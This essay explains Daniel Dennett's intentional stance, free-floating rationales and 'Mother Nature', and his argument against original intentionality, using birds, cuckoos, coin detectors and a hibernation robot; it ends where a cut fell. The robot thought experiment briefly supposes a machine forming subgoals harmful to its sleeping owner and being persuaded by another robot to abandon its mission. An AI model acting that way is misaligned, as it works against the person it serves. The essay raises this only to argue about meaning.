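# Dennett's "Mother Nature" and free-floating rationales: reading purposes into natural selection

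## What do the intentional stance and natural selection mean here?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University for most of his career. He asked what it takes for something to have beliefs and desires, and how natural selection, a mindless process, could produce creatures that have them. His answers led him to describe natural selection as if it chose designs for reasons. He called the imagined chooser "Mother Nature" and the reasons "free-floating rationales". These are reasons why a trait is good for its bearer that explain why the trait exists, even if nobody has ever thought of them. Dennett held that biologists cannot in practice do without this way of talking. Some philosophers of biology reply that it is a metaphor biologists could drop, and others that it misdescribes how evolution works.

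To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know Dennett's account of what people do when they treat a thing as a rational agent, the ordinary theory of natural selection, and the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between the property that causes success and the properties that merely come along with it.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) explained his framework in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways, which Dennett called stances.

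A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could trace the effects of the input energy through every component until the machine prints its reply, but a computer has far too many relevant physical variables for this to be practical. People therefore take the physical stance toward a computer mainly when something simple has gone wrong, as when they predict that it will do nothing because nobody has plugged it in. This is the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown.

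From the design stance, the player assumes that the machine works as designed. A player who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions on paper, without knowing what the hardware is made of. The description can be coarse or fine. Its smallest parts may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches, as long as the player assumes that each part does its job. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions, and the method becomes impractical when the program is too complex to follow. Dennett judged that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

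Finally, a player who takes the intentional stance asks which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. The player assumes that the machine works as designed and is designed well enough to find the best move. The computer's information can include facts about its opponent, so a player with a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops will expect different moves depending on whether he thinks the computer has learned of it.

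Dennett listed the ways that predictions of this kind go wrong. The program may have a flaw that leads it into a bad move. Its goals and information may not single out one best move, or the player may misjudge what information it has. The player may also be worse at chess than the computer, as every human now is. A person can still predict that the program will win, but often cannot say how. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that even in ordinary play the stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty.

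The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. When their predictions conflict, the physical stance overrides the design stance, and the design stance overrides the intentional stance, but the more reliable stance usually requires more calculation than anyone can do.

### What counts as an intentional system

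For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system if an observer can reliably predict what it does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would be rational for it to do. This holds "whatever its innards", as he put it in the abstract of a 1988 article, reproduced in the *Intentional Stance* entry of the online catalogue PsychTable. The test does not require settling whether the thing really has beliefs. Dennett remarked that one may speak of a computer's beliefs or of its "information-store", and the prediction comes out the same.

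Stich (2011), in the critical essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, uses one of Dennett's own examples to show how little the intentional stance commits anyone to. One robot, Ruth, runs the same program as a woman called Mary. Another robot, Sally, runs a different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to either robot predicts its actions as well as it predicts Mary's, so the stance does not distinguish among the three. Stich also quotes Dennett's rough rules for choosing what to ascribe. Under these rules, a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its needs for information and its history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practicable means of meeting them. It does what would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

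Dennett allowed that one may take the intentional stance toward a thermostat, which "wants" the room at a certain temperature and "believes" that it is too cold. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition: talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it unites behaviours that nothing else unites. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one stimulus and one response cover every case, and "it wants food" adds nothing. The same is true of a thermostat. But if an animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, the only thing these episodes have in common is that they tend to bring it food. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

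Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that a concept one theorist treats as unifying may be shorthand for a list of reflexes to another, and that the differences are matters of degree. Even so, Bennett's condition is a useful check on any claim that something is an intentional system, because it requires that talk of wanting let an observer predict something a simpler description would miss.

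### Real patterns

Dennett used a definition of a real pattern, drawn from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness, to answer sceptics who grant that the intentional stance predicts well but deny that it describes anything. By this definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than what Dennett calls a bit map, which records them element by element, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a grid of 900 dots might have ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots and ten white dots alternating along each row. Its bit map takes 900 bits, but the instruction "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" is far shorter. If some dots are flipped at random, the instruction still helps, but the sender must add a list of exceptions, which grows with the noise. With a quarter of the dots flipped, the shortest code needs about 730 bits on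 average. With half flipped, it needs all 900, so no pattern remains.

Dennett then applied the idea to a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and one rule determines its next state. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Prediction from the physical stance is perfect here, since the rule has no exceptions. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells, on the order of ten trillion, could work as a general-purpose computer and so could play chess. An observer who knows only the rule must calculate the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next move. An observer who knows that the arrangement plays chess can predict the next move by working out the best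 one in his head. He may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine. But he could not be right so often with so little work unless the arrangement had some real order. Dennett contrasted this with astrology, whose followers also think they see patterns, though nobody has grown rich by betting on them.

The definition is easy to meet. The tides are a real pattern, but no one thinks the sea plans them, so showing that a pattern is real does not show that it is a pattern of thought. The definition also allows two real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two observers who bet on a woman's behaviour using different interpretations of her beliefs. Each wins more than chance would predict and treats the losses as noise. They disagree on particular cases, including serious ones, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation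 the true one.

### What natural selection is

Dennett justified taking the intentional stance toward living things by appealing to natural selection. He imagines explorers who land on a planet full of moving, multiplying things quite unlike any on Earth. If the explorers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, they can expect the creatures to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and propagate. They can identify the dangers and the food, work out what such a creature ought to want and notice, and begin to predict its behavior. Dennett added that a theory which credits anything with messages or commands "takes out a loan of intelligence" and must repay it by explaining the reader of the messages in simpler terms. He wanted to repay the loan by explaining an animal's intelligence by its design, and its design by natural selection. A critic may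 fairly worry that describing selection itself in terms of reasons takes out another loan.

Natural selection takes place in any population that meets three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in some trait.
- **Heredity:** offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait.
- **Differences in reproductive success:** individuals with one form of the trait leave more offspring, on average, than individuals with another, because of that difference.

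A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a population contains fast and slow runners, that offspring always match their parent, and that fast runners leave 11 offspring for every 10 that slow runners leave. If p is the share of fast runners now, their share in the next generation is

p′ = 11p / (11p + 10(1 − p)).

Fast runners who start as 1 per cent of a population make up more than 99 per cent of it after a hundred generations. When biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, they mean this kind of process.

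The formula contains only the present share and the present rates of reproduction, so a variant that harms its bearers now loses ground, even if one further mutation would have made it excellent. Dennett fully agreed with the biologist Richard Lewontin that "the dynamics of natural selection does not include foresight". He wrote that selection "can only filter", meaning that it will spread a suitable variant if one arises, but variants do not arise because they would be suitable. His example is a snail with a parasite that castrates it. The snail may evolve a good defence. If it does not, the parasite may drive its host, and so itself, to extinction, or the two may go on in a rough cycle. This is more cautious than his position in 1971, when he based the assumption of optimal design on "faith in natural selection" and thought that evolution must do its job over the long run.

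*Fitness* is the number of offspring that an organism of a certain type can expect to leave in its environment, usually compared with its rivals. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. If fitness were the number of offspring actually left, it would be true by definition that the fitter leave more. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because selection favoured it in the past for some effect it had. It may no longer be useful. For example, a strong appetite for sugar may not help people with plenty to eat. The *function* of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because hearts spread as a result of pumping blood. Some philosophers use "function" for whatever a part contributes at present, but most of the argument over Mother Nature concerns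 the historical sense.

### Selection for and selection of

The heart's two effects raise the general problem that whatever selection spreads has many properties, and only some of them explain why it spreads. Sober illustrated the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child puts in balls of several sizes and shakes it, the largest stay at the top and only the smallest reach the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green.

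The shaking therefore selects both the green balls and the small ones, because they are the same balls. Sober would say that there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness. Selection for a property means that having the property caused the success. Selection of a thing covers whatever came through, along with all its other properties. We can check which property caused the success by changing one and keeping the other. Small red balls would still fall to the bottom, and large green balls would stay where they were.

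The same holds in biology. Human blood is red because of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. There was selection for carrying oxygen, but only selection of red blood, because the redness came with the haemoglobin. Philosophers dispute whether the distinction is always as clear in nature as it is in the toy, especially when two properties always occur together.

### Why "wants" and "believes" resist substitution

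Most true sentences stay true if you replace one name for a thing with another name for it. Walter Scott wrote the novel *Waverley*, so if George IV dined with Scott, he dined with the author of *Waverley*. Bertrand Russell pointed out in "On Denoting" (1905) that this breaks down for sentences about states of mind. George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he surely did not wish to know whether Scott was Scott.

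Verbs such as "wants", "believes" and "wishes to know" have this feature because they report how a person thinks of a thing as well as which thing it is. Dennett used it as a working mark of intentionality, the property of being about something. By his test, an idiom is intentional if replacing one term with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Another sign he gave is that the objects of such verbs need not exist, as when a man looks for the Fountain of Youth.

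"Selection for" behaves in a similar way. In Sober's toy, "the small balls" and "the green balls" pick out the same objects, yet "there was selection for being small" is true and "there was selection for being green" is false. Dennett's case for Mother Nature relies on this likeness, since it suggests that selection, like a person, can be sensitive to a thing under one description and not under another. But the likeness alone does not show that selecting resembles choosing, because substitution also fails with words that have nothing to do with minds, such as "necessarily". Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but it is not necessary that there are more than seven planets. Dennett admitted in 1971 that his way of defining the intentional was "apparently slapdash". He relied on people's agreement about particular cases, and people do not agree about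 natural selection.

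## What is a free-floating rationale?

Dennett introduced the free-floating rationale in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), a paper about how to describe animals. He was writing for ethologists, who study animal behaviour. Some of them had begun to ask what animals think, but they had no suitable vocabulary for it. Behaviourists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner rejected explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires, and nobody knew enough about animal brains to describe how they process information. Dennett suggested that ethologists use the intentional stance in the meantime and test its predictions against what the animals did.

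The same paper defends adaptationism, the practice of explaining an organism's traits as adaptations. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked this practice as the "Panglossian paradigm", after Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Their best-known example was what they called the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular surfaces between the arches that support its domes. Anyone who rests a dome on round arches gets spandrels, but mosaics fill those at St Mark's so well that a visitor might think the builders made them for that purpose. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are similar by-products. They also complained that when one story about what a trait is good for fails, adaptationists simply think of another.

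Dennett replied that Skinner had made much the same complaint about explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, since anyone whose explanation fails can always ascribe another belief. He thought both complaints identified real ways to misuse a method, but neither showed the method to be unsound when used carefully. He also thought the two methods were closely related. An ethologist who takes the intentional stance assumes that the animal acts rationally, and an adaptationist assumes that the trait is a good solution to some problem. The free-floating rationale is his account of what happens when the ethologist's kind of explanation fails and the adaptationist's kind replaces it.

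### From the bird to nobody

Many birds that nest on the ground put on a "distraction display" when a predator comes near. The parent moves away from the nest, trailing a wing as if it were broken, and the predator follows the parent instead of finding the chicks.

Suppose that the bird does this to deceive. Dennett borrowed a device from the biologist Richard Dawkins and wrote out the soliloquy that such a bird would need. The bird knows that it cannot protect its chicks and that the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The bird also knows that the predator would like to eat it, but will chase it only if the predator thinks there is a reasonable chance of catching it. The bird concludes that it could convince the predator by seeming unable to fly, so it pretends to have a broken wing. A bird that reasoned like this would have beliefs about the predator's beliefs and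 a plan for changing them.

Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird is so clever. A more realistic soliloquy would report only that a predator is coming and that the bird suddenly feels an urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance". Dennett still called the display deception, and gave up only the claim that the bird has the reason. The display evolved because it deceives predators, and to explain why birds perform it on just these occasions, we must pick out its power to deceive from all the other facts about their ancestors' lives. If neither the bird nor its ancestors recognised the rationale, who did? Dennett answered "Mother Nature herself", and added, "That is to say: nobody." In his words, "we pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype", the inherited make-up that selection changes over the generations.

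The genotype does not represent the reason any more than the bird does. Genes help to build a bird that dances when a predator approaches, but nothing in them is about fooling anyone. The last step makes better sense as a change in what we are explaining, from why this bird is trailing its wing now to why birds of its kind do so at all. The facts mentioned in the soliloquy (helpless chicks, a hungry predator that ignores prey it cannot catch) answer the second question well, although the soliloquy was a bad answer to the first.

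For comparison, Dennett pointed to the eye spots on the wings of some moths and butterflies. No one has ever supposed that the insects thought these up, but he wrote that the deceptive rationale is still "there", meaning that there is a domain within which it is predictive. For example, we should not expect eye spots where bats hunt moths and birds do not, because a visual trick would do little against hunters that hardly use their eyes.

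He added that we keep the rationale only "if it is no coincidence" that the clever behaviour occurred. Many benefits fail this test. The thump of the heart is useful to doctors, but it has no rationale, because there was no selection for it. Biological spandrels lack a rationale for the same reason. Gould and Lewontin's objection therefore still applies to each proposed rationale separately, and a biologist who proposes one needs evidence that the benefit explains the trait.

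One kind of evidence for a free-floating rationale concerns what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) gives the example of ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants have no idea of death or hygiene. They react to oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off as they decay. The post argues that if decay had released some other chemical, ants would probably have evolved to react to that one instead. A reader objected in the comments that without oleic acid the ants might have adopted a completely different strategy. The objection is fair, but it casts much more doubt on how selection would have solved the problem of corpses than on whether corpses were the problem.

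### The cuckoo chick

Dennett's most quoted example is the young cuckoo. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, which raises the chick as its own. Soon after it hatches, while still blind, the chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest.

The rationale is that the foster parents can bring only so much food, every egg left in the nest may become a rival for it, and a chick with no rivals gets it all. To act on this reasoning, the chick would have to know that eggs hatch, that hatchlings eat and that its foster parents can bring only a limited amount of food. It is a day or two old and has seen none of this. Dennett held that its behaviour still has a point, and that the point exists for the chick because the chick benefits. He left how far the rationale is the chick's own, and how far it floats free, as a question for investigation.

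An observer could investigate this by altering the nest. If the chick throws out a pebble as readily as an egg, it is responding to the feel of an object, not to a competitor. If it spared eggs that could not hatch, or stopped when food was plentiful, its behaviour would follow the reason more closely, and we would have some grounds for crediting the chick with a small part of that reason.

There is a rationale for the foster parents to feed whatever gapes at them from their own nest, because it is nearly always their own offspring, but none for feeding a cuckoo, which brings them no benefit. A free-floating rationale therefore belongs to a general way of behaving that was beneficial on average, and a single act can fall under it while harming the animal. The rationale also does not justify the behavior in any wider sense. The killing of the host's brood has a rationale only in that it benefits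 cuckoos.

The cuckoo also shows how easily a rationale can look complete before anyone has tested it. Cowbirds grow up in other birds' nests too, but their chicks usually leave the other eggs alone. If competition for food fully explained why cuckoo chicks throw out eggs, we would expect cowbird chicks to do the same. Anyone who offers this rationale for cuckoos needs to explain what is different for cowbirds.

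### Degrees of having a reason

A person who plans a murder knows what he is doing and why, and could tell us, while the cuckoo chick knows neither. Dennett agreed that the difference is vast, but he thought it was made up of many small differences, with a long series of intermediate cases.

Organisms at one end of the range understand nothing. Dennett (2018), in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a summary of his book, gives the example of a bacterium. An engineer could explain why each of its parts is built as it is, and the bacterium benefits from this design although nothing in it understands the explanation. The same is true of the strangler fig, which grows around other trees and exploits them.

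Learning brings an animal's behaviour closer to the reasons for it. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) returned to four kinds of creature from his earlier work. A Darwinian creature has the behaviour that selection gave its ancestors. A Skinnerian creature tries things out and repeats whatever brings a reward. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its options in an internal model before it acts. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses thinking tools from its culture, above all words.

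Dennett called these four kinds caricatures and was more interested in what falls between them. Rats, for instance, can learn to avoid a food with a distinctive smell after it has made them ill just once, which is known as the Garcia effect. The rat behaves as if it had updated a model of the world and drawn the sensible conclusion. Dennett said that it has a design improvement "with a Popperian rationale", but that anyone can trick it, because it relies mindlessly on the smell. The reason for avoiding the food is that it is poisonous, and the rat tracks that reason only where smell and poison go together.

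The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can act for reasons of its own without conceptualising them. On her view, the ability to take an idea out of one context and draw inferences from it in any other belongs to theoretical reasoning, and an agent can have practical reasons without it. An animal could therefore do more than the cuckoo chick and still be unable to state a reason to itself or anyone else.

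People do not always understand the reasons for what they do either. Dennett noted that we find certain things disgusting, typically for good reasons that scientists are only now discovering. Children, and adults too, use words competently before they have thought about what words are. A review of his 2017 book in The New York Review of Books concluded that most of what people do, from digesting a meal to turning sounds into sentences, happens "for reasons that are not our reasons". A person can also have an excellent reason of her own that differs from the free-floating one. *Nature's Mind* makes this point about sex, which has the biological function of reproduction, though people pursue it as a goal in itself and reason carefully about how to get it. An animal that does not know the biological reason for its behavior may therefore still have reasons of its own.

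### Why Dretske wanted a line

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning marked a sharp division in this series. He wanted to know how the *meaning* of a state in an animal's head, and not just its physical structure, could affect what the animal does. Suppose a young bird's brain enters a certain state whenever the bird sees a certain kind of butterfly. The bird eats one, finds it foul, and from then on the state makes it turn away. The state now controls the bird's movements because of what it indicates, so its meaning helps to explain the behaviour. A cuckoo chick has learned nothing like this in its short life. On Dretske's account the chick has no beliefs or reasons behind what it does, and he accepted the consequence that there are no innate beliefs.

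Dennett had three replies. The simplest is that selection, like learning, is a process of trial and error. If a history of good and bad results can give meaning to a state an animal acquires by learning, a longer history of the same sort should be able to give meaning to one it inherits. The second challenges Dretske's distinction between a period in which the state is still acquiring its meaning and a later period in which the meaning is fixed, which he needed to explain how the animal can make mistakes. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who agreed with Dennett about little else here, had already questioned whether anything marks the end of the first period.

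In his last reply, Dennett questions the point of drawing a line at all. Dretske was looking for systems that follow meanings in a principled way, rather than merely doing the appropriate thing most of the time. In his 1993 response to critics, Dennett said that there are no such systems, "human or otherwise", only better and worse approximations to an ideal, which he compared to a frictionless bearing. He pointed to real engineers, some of whom habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, while others have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design. If we say that engineers respond to reasons and natural selection does not, we need to know how sensitive to reasons a system must be to count, and the less gifted engineers make that hard to settle.

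These replies are not equally strong. The whistle example shows only that the boundary is blurred, and a blurred boundary can still separate two different things. The point about engineers has a similar weakness, because even a dull engineer can represent a reason and natural selection cannot. The comparison between learning and selection is stronger, but a defender of Dretske can answer it. An orchestra that auditions for sight-reading will consist of good sight-readers, but the audition does not explain why any one of them can read music. Similarly, the defender may say, selection explains why the population consists of chicks that eject eggs, but not why this chick ejects them. The butterfly lesson does explain why this particular bird turns away. So the dispute depends partly on what we want to explain. The chick's lack of learning does not matter if we want to know why the behaviour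 exists at all, which is what Dennett's rationales are meant to explain, but it matters a great deal if we want to know whether the chick itself is acting for a reason.

### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett summed up these ideas as "competence without comprehension". An organism is competent if it reliably does the right thing, and it comprehends if it understands what it is doing and why. Dennett thought that comprehension usually comes from competence. We tend to assume that competence comes from comprehension, as when a student passes an exam because she understands the subject. Dennett credited Darwin with a "strange inversion of reasoning", by which mind and understanding are recent products of evolution and not the source of the design in nature. He credited the mathematician Alan Turing with a similar inversion. "Computer" used to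 be a job that required understanding arithmetic, and Turing saw that a machine made of switches could do the same work flawlessly without understanding any of it.

Dennett's favourite illustration, which he used in an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, compares a termite castle with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí planned his church in advance and directed others to build it, whereas no termite has a plan of the castle. Each termite moves material in response to what it meets, and thousands of these responses produce the shape. There may be good reasons for the shape, and a biologist can work them out, but until somebody does, they are not in any mind.

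Dennett pointed out a limit to comparisons of this kind in his reply to Clatterbuck. People with small roles in a large institution may be badly wrong about what it is doing, but unlike termites, they can at least wonder what it is all about.

Because competence without comprehension is so common, Dennett also wanted researchers to start from the hypothesis that an animal lacks human-level comprehension and to give that up only when the evidence requires it. The primatologist Frans de Waal had written that, if chimpanzees behave as we do, the simplest assumption is that the psychological processes behind the behaviour are similar. Dennett agreed that this assumption was the simplest and very attractive, but advised setting it aside. This makes him less generous to animals than his talk of deceiving birds may suggest, since the free-floating rationale lets him call a behaviour clever without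 crediting the animal with understanding it.

In "The Evolution of Reasons" (2014), Dennett put the same contrast as two questions. "How come?" asks what process led to something, which need not be for anything. "What for?" asks for a purpose. A physicist can explain how come the planets go around the sun, but there is no answer to what they do it for. Dennett claimed that evolution "starts with how come and arrives at what for". The lifeless world already contained cycles, such as the seasons, the tides and thousands of chemical reactions. Some chemical cycles came to run inside membranes, which kept collisions from disrupting them. Things that were better at persisting and reproducing than their rivals became more common, and from then on there were reasons why their parts were arranged one way and not another. He thought the change was gradual, so there was no first purpose.

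### Are these reasons at all?

In a note to an article that criticises talk of evolving things as agents, Veit (2021), in *Agential Thinking*, remarks that the English word "reason" is ambiguous. It has at least three uses that matter here:

- **A consideration that favours something.** If the ice on a pond is thin, that is a reason to stay off it, whether or not anybody knows that it is thin.
- **A cause that explains something.** Frost may be the reason that a pipe burst, but the frost does not count in favour of bursting.
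- **A motive that somebody acts on.** A man's reason for crossing the pond may be to get home sooner. He can have this motive even if he is wrong and the route is longer.

A free-floating rationale must be a consideration that both favours a trait and helps cause it. It need not be anyone's motive, since Dennett says that nobody has one. A bird's trailing wing draws predators away from its chicks, and this fact both counts in favour of the display and explains why it spread. Both conditions are necessary. Wings might be very good for pigs, but pigs have none, so the advantage explains nothing. Frost explains a burst pipe, but only as an answer to "how come?", because it doesn't count in favour of the bursting. Natural selection meets both conditions, since a variant spreads because of what it does for those that have it.

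Strictly, a free-floating rationale is a consideration that favoured a behaviour in the ancestors' circumstances, and it explains the behaviour whether or not it still favours it. If the birds settle on an island without predators, their descendants may go on performing the display for some time. The old rationale would still explain why they do it, but nothing would now count in favour of the display.

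A critic can accept all this and still doubt that "favours" means anything in a world without minds. Boulders of hard rock outlast boulders of soft rock, but hardness is not good for a boulder. The philosopher Joseph Rouse argues in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* that living things differ from boulders because their processes can succeed or fail by a standard of their own. To be alive is to do what allows one to go on living, and an organism that stops doing this dies, although its material may persist for some time. So Rouse agrees with Dennett that living things have purposes in a legitimate sense, and that Darwin did not abolish them.

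But Rouse denies that purposes of this kind amount to reasons. A reason has to be distinct from what it is a reason for, as a premise is distinct from the conclusion it supports. Everything in an organism's life contributes to keeping the whole going, and only success counts, however the organism achieves it. Rouse thinks nothing in this process marks off some parts as reasons and others as what they are reasons for. He gives the example of vervet monkeys, which make different alarm calls for snakes, leopards and eagles. "Leopard" is not an adequate translation of the leopard call, because the call bears equally on how urgent the danger is, which way to run and whether relatives nearby have noticed. Rouse thinks the monkeys respond to the situation as a whole, as something that calls for crying out and fleeing, without dividing it into a fact and a conclusion.

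This objection works better against some rationales than others. It is hard to say exactly what a vervet's call means, and Dennett did not expect a precise answer in such cases. The division seems clear enough with the cuckoo, since the eggs would become rivals and the chick removes them. Rouse could answer that biologists put the division there when they write the story down, and he would be right that the sentence about rivals is ours. But whether chicks with rivals get less food does not depend on how anyone describes it, and if they did not get less, the habit could not have spread through that advantage.

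The most obvious objection is that a reason needs a reasoner. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, does not dispute the biology of the bird example but objects to the word "rationale". In ordinary use, "deceive" implies intention, so when we say that a bird deceives, we attribute to it a kind of action it cannot perform. Benzon would accept a technical sense of "deceive" that leaves out the intention, but he rejects the further suggestion that there is a reason somewhere out in the world. He argues that the reason is an idea in Dennett's mind and ours, and that it corresponds to a pattern of interaction among bird, chicks and predator that does exist in the world. In a later post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), he adds that the term "free-floating rationale" is redundant once someone has spotted the pattern.

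Dennett, who had heard complaints like this for decades, compared free-floating rationales to numbers and centres of gravity. The planets had a number before anyone could count, and asteroids had centres of gravity before physicists could calculate them. In the same way, he said, there are "reasons that exist independently of any reasoners", and biologists discover them. He also suggested, less charitably, that many thinkers shy away from any hypothesis that "smacks of teleology" much as a rat shies away from the smell of bad food. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Benzon's objection.

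The comparison with centres of gravity answers part of the objection. It shows that even an abstract fact can hold before anyone thinks of it, but not that a free-floating rationale is a reason. A centre of gravity can be calculated from the distribution of mass, and nobody claims that it is a reason for or against anything.

Ordinary usage gives Dennett better support. Thin ice is a reason to stay off the pond even if nobody will ever learn that it is thin, so a fact can favour something even if nobody has considered it. The claim that a reason needs a reasoner is true of motives, but Dennett does not say that there are motives without minds. A careful critic can still argue that thin ice is a reason for people because they could find out about it and turn back. A moth could never find out anything that would lead it to choose eye spots, so it is unclear for whom the deceptiveness of eye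 spots is a reason.

Dennett can point out that a population of moths does respond to the advantage, although no moth does. Over many generations, moths whose spots deceive birds become more common, and this would stop if the spots no longer deceived birds. Whether the population is responding to a reason depends on how much a thing must be able to do to count as responding to one. Dennett thinks there is no minimum, and that selection, the rat and Gaudí show the same kind of responsiveness in increasing degrees. Critics such as Rouse think reasons begin only with creatures that can articulate them, so for them the word "rationale" in "free-floating rationale" is borrowed from the human case.

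## Why does Dennett say that Mother Nature has intentions?

A free-floating rationale is a reason why a trait exists that no one had in mind. Dennett (1988) went much further in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, arguing that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection in the same way that a map or a robot gets its meaning from people.

Beliefs have intentionality because they can be about things such as icebergs, whereas icebergs are not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987, *Intentionality*). Many philosophers distinguish derived from original intentionality. A thing with derived intentionality gets its meaning from the purposes of its makers or users. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information about thousands of things only because people wrote it to be read. If someone puts its text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that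 he is talking to somebody, but the machine is still a tool whose meaning is derived. A thing with original intentionality has its meaning in its own right, and the standard example is a human mind.

The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of this distinction. According to the entry on him in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, words derive their meaning from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, which is biologically more basic.

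Dennett traced his essay to a 1985 discussion with Jerry Fodor and others about how a thing can misrepresent the world. He suggested that they begin with a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett had assumed that Fodor was on his side, and he wrote the essay to show that the vending machine was relevant.

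### The coin detector

Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He calls the device a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, which we might translate as "genuine US quarter here now". It sometimes rejects good quarters, and sometimes goes into Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless piece of metal of the right size and weight.

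The laws of nature guarantee that a good enough slug will produce Q, just as a quarter will, so physics alone does not make the slug a mistake. We could describe the device as a detector of quarters-or-slugs that has made no error. We call it a quarter detector that sometimes goes wrong only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

Now suppose that someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine cannot tell them apart. Nothing inside the device changes, and it goes into the same physical state in response to the same objects. But its owner now wants quarter-balboas, so the meaning of the state changes to "quarter-balboa here now", and a US quarter counts as a slug.

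Dennett thinks the meaning of the device's responses changes when someone chooses it for a new job. Its past record doesn't determine what they mean, even if its counter reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service and nobody resets it before the flight. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked the device because it detects quarter-balboas, then the first quarter-balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though later responses may mean something once somebody notices that the device is useful and puts it to work.

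Most of Dennett's opponents would agree with all this, since the device is an artifact, but they disagree when he says the same about people. In his example, Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose we then move Jones to a planet that has no horses but does have "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he believe, wrongly, that there is a horse outside, or, rightly, that there is a schmorse? Anyone who feels there must be a true answer, however hard it is to find, believes in original intentionality. Dennett thinks there may be nothing to find, just as there is nothing more to find out about the device once we know who made it, who chose it and what it does.

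### The sleeper's robot

Comparing a person with something as simple as a coin detector may seem unfair, so Dennett asks us to imagine a much more complicated artifact. In his example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for about four hundred years, and you cannot rely on your distant descendants to look after it.

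You could build a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, but it could not move if someone decided to build a road there. The alternative is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy. These two solutions correspond roughly to plants and animals. You will be asleep and unable to steer the robot, so you must build it to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have the same idea, your robot will have to compete with theirs for fuel, and it may do better by allying with some of them.

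Such a robot would work out its own subsidiary goals, some of which might take a century to achieve, and some of which might be bad for you. Another robot could persuade yours to give up its mission, or even to destroy itself, although you designed every part of it to keep you alive. Your robot could also report on its own internal states, and Dennett thinks these reports would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about what those states mean.

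If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, however, this robot does not really plan, decide or see anything. Its states mean something only because you had a purpose in building it. Dennett asks opponents who accept this conclusion to apply it to themselves. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot act quickly or on good information, but they last longer if they are in bodies that can. In this picture, our genes are like the sleeper and we are like the robot. We can also abandon the purpose we exist for, as people do when they decide not to have children.

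### The argument step by step

Dennett did not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

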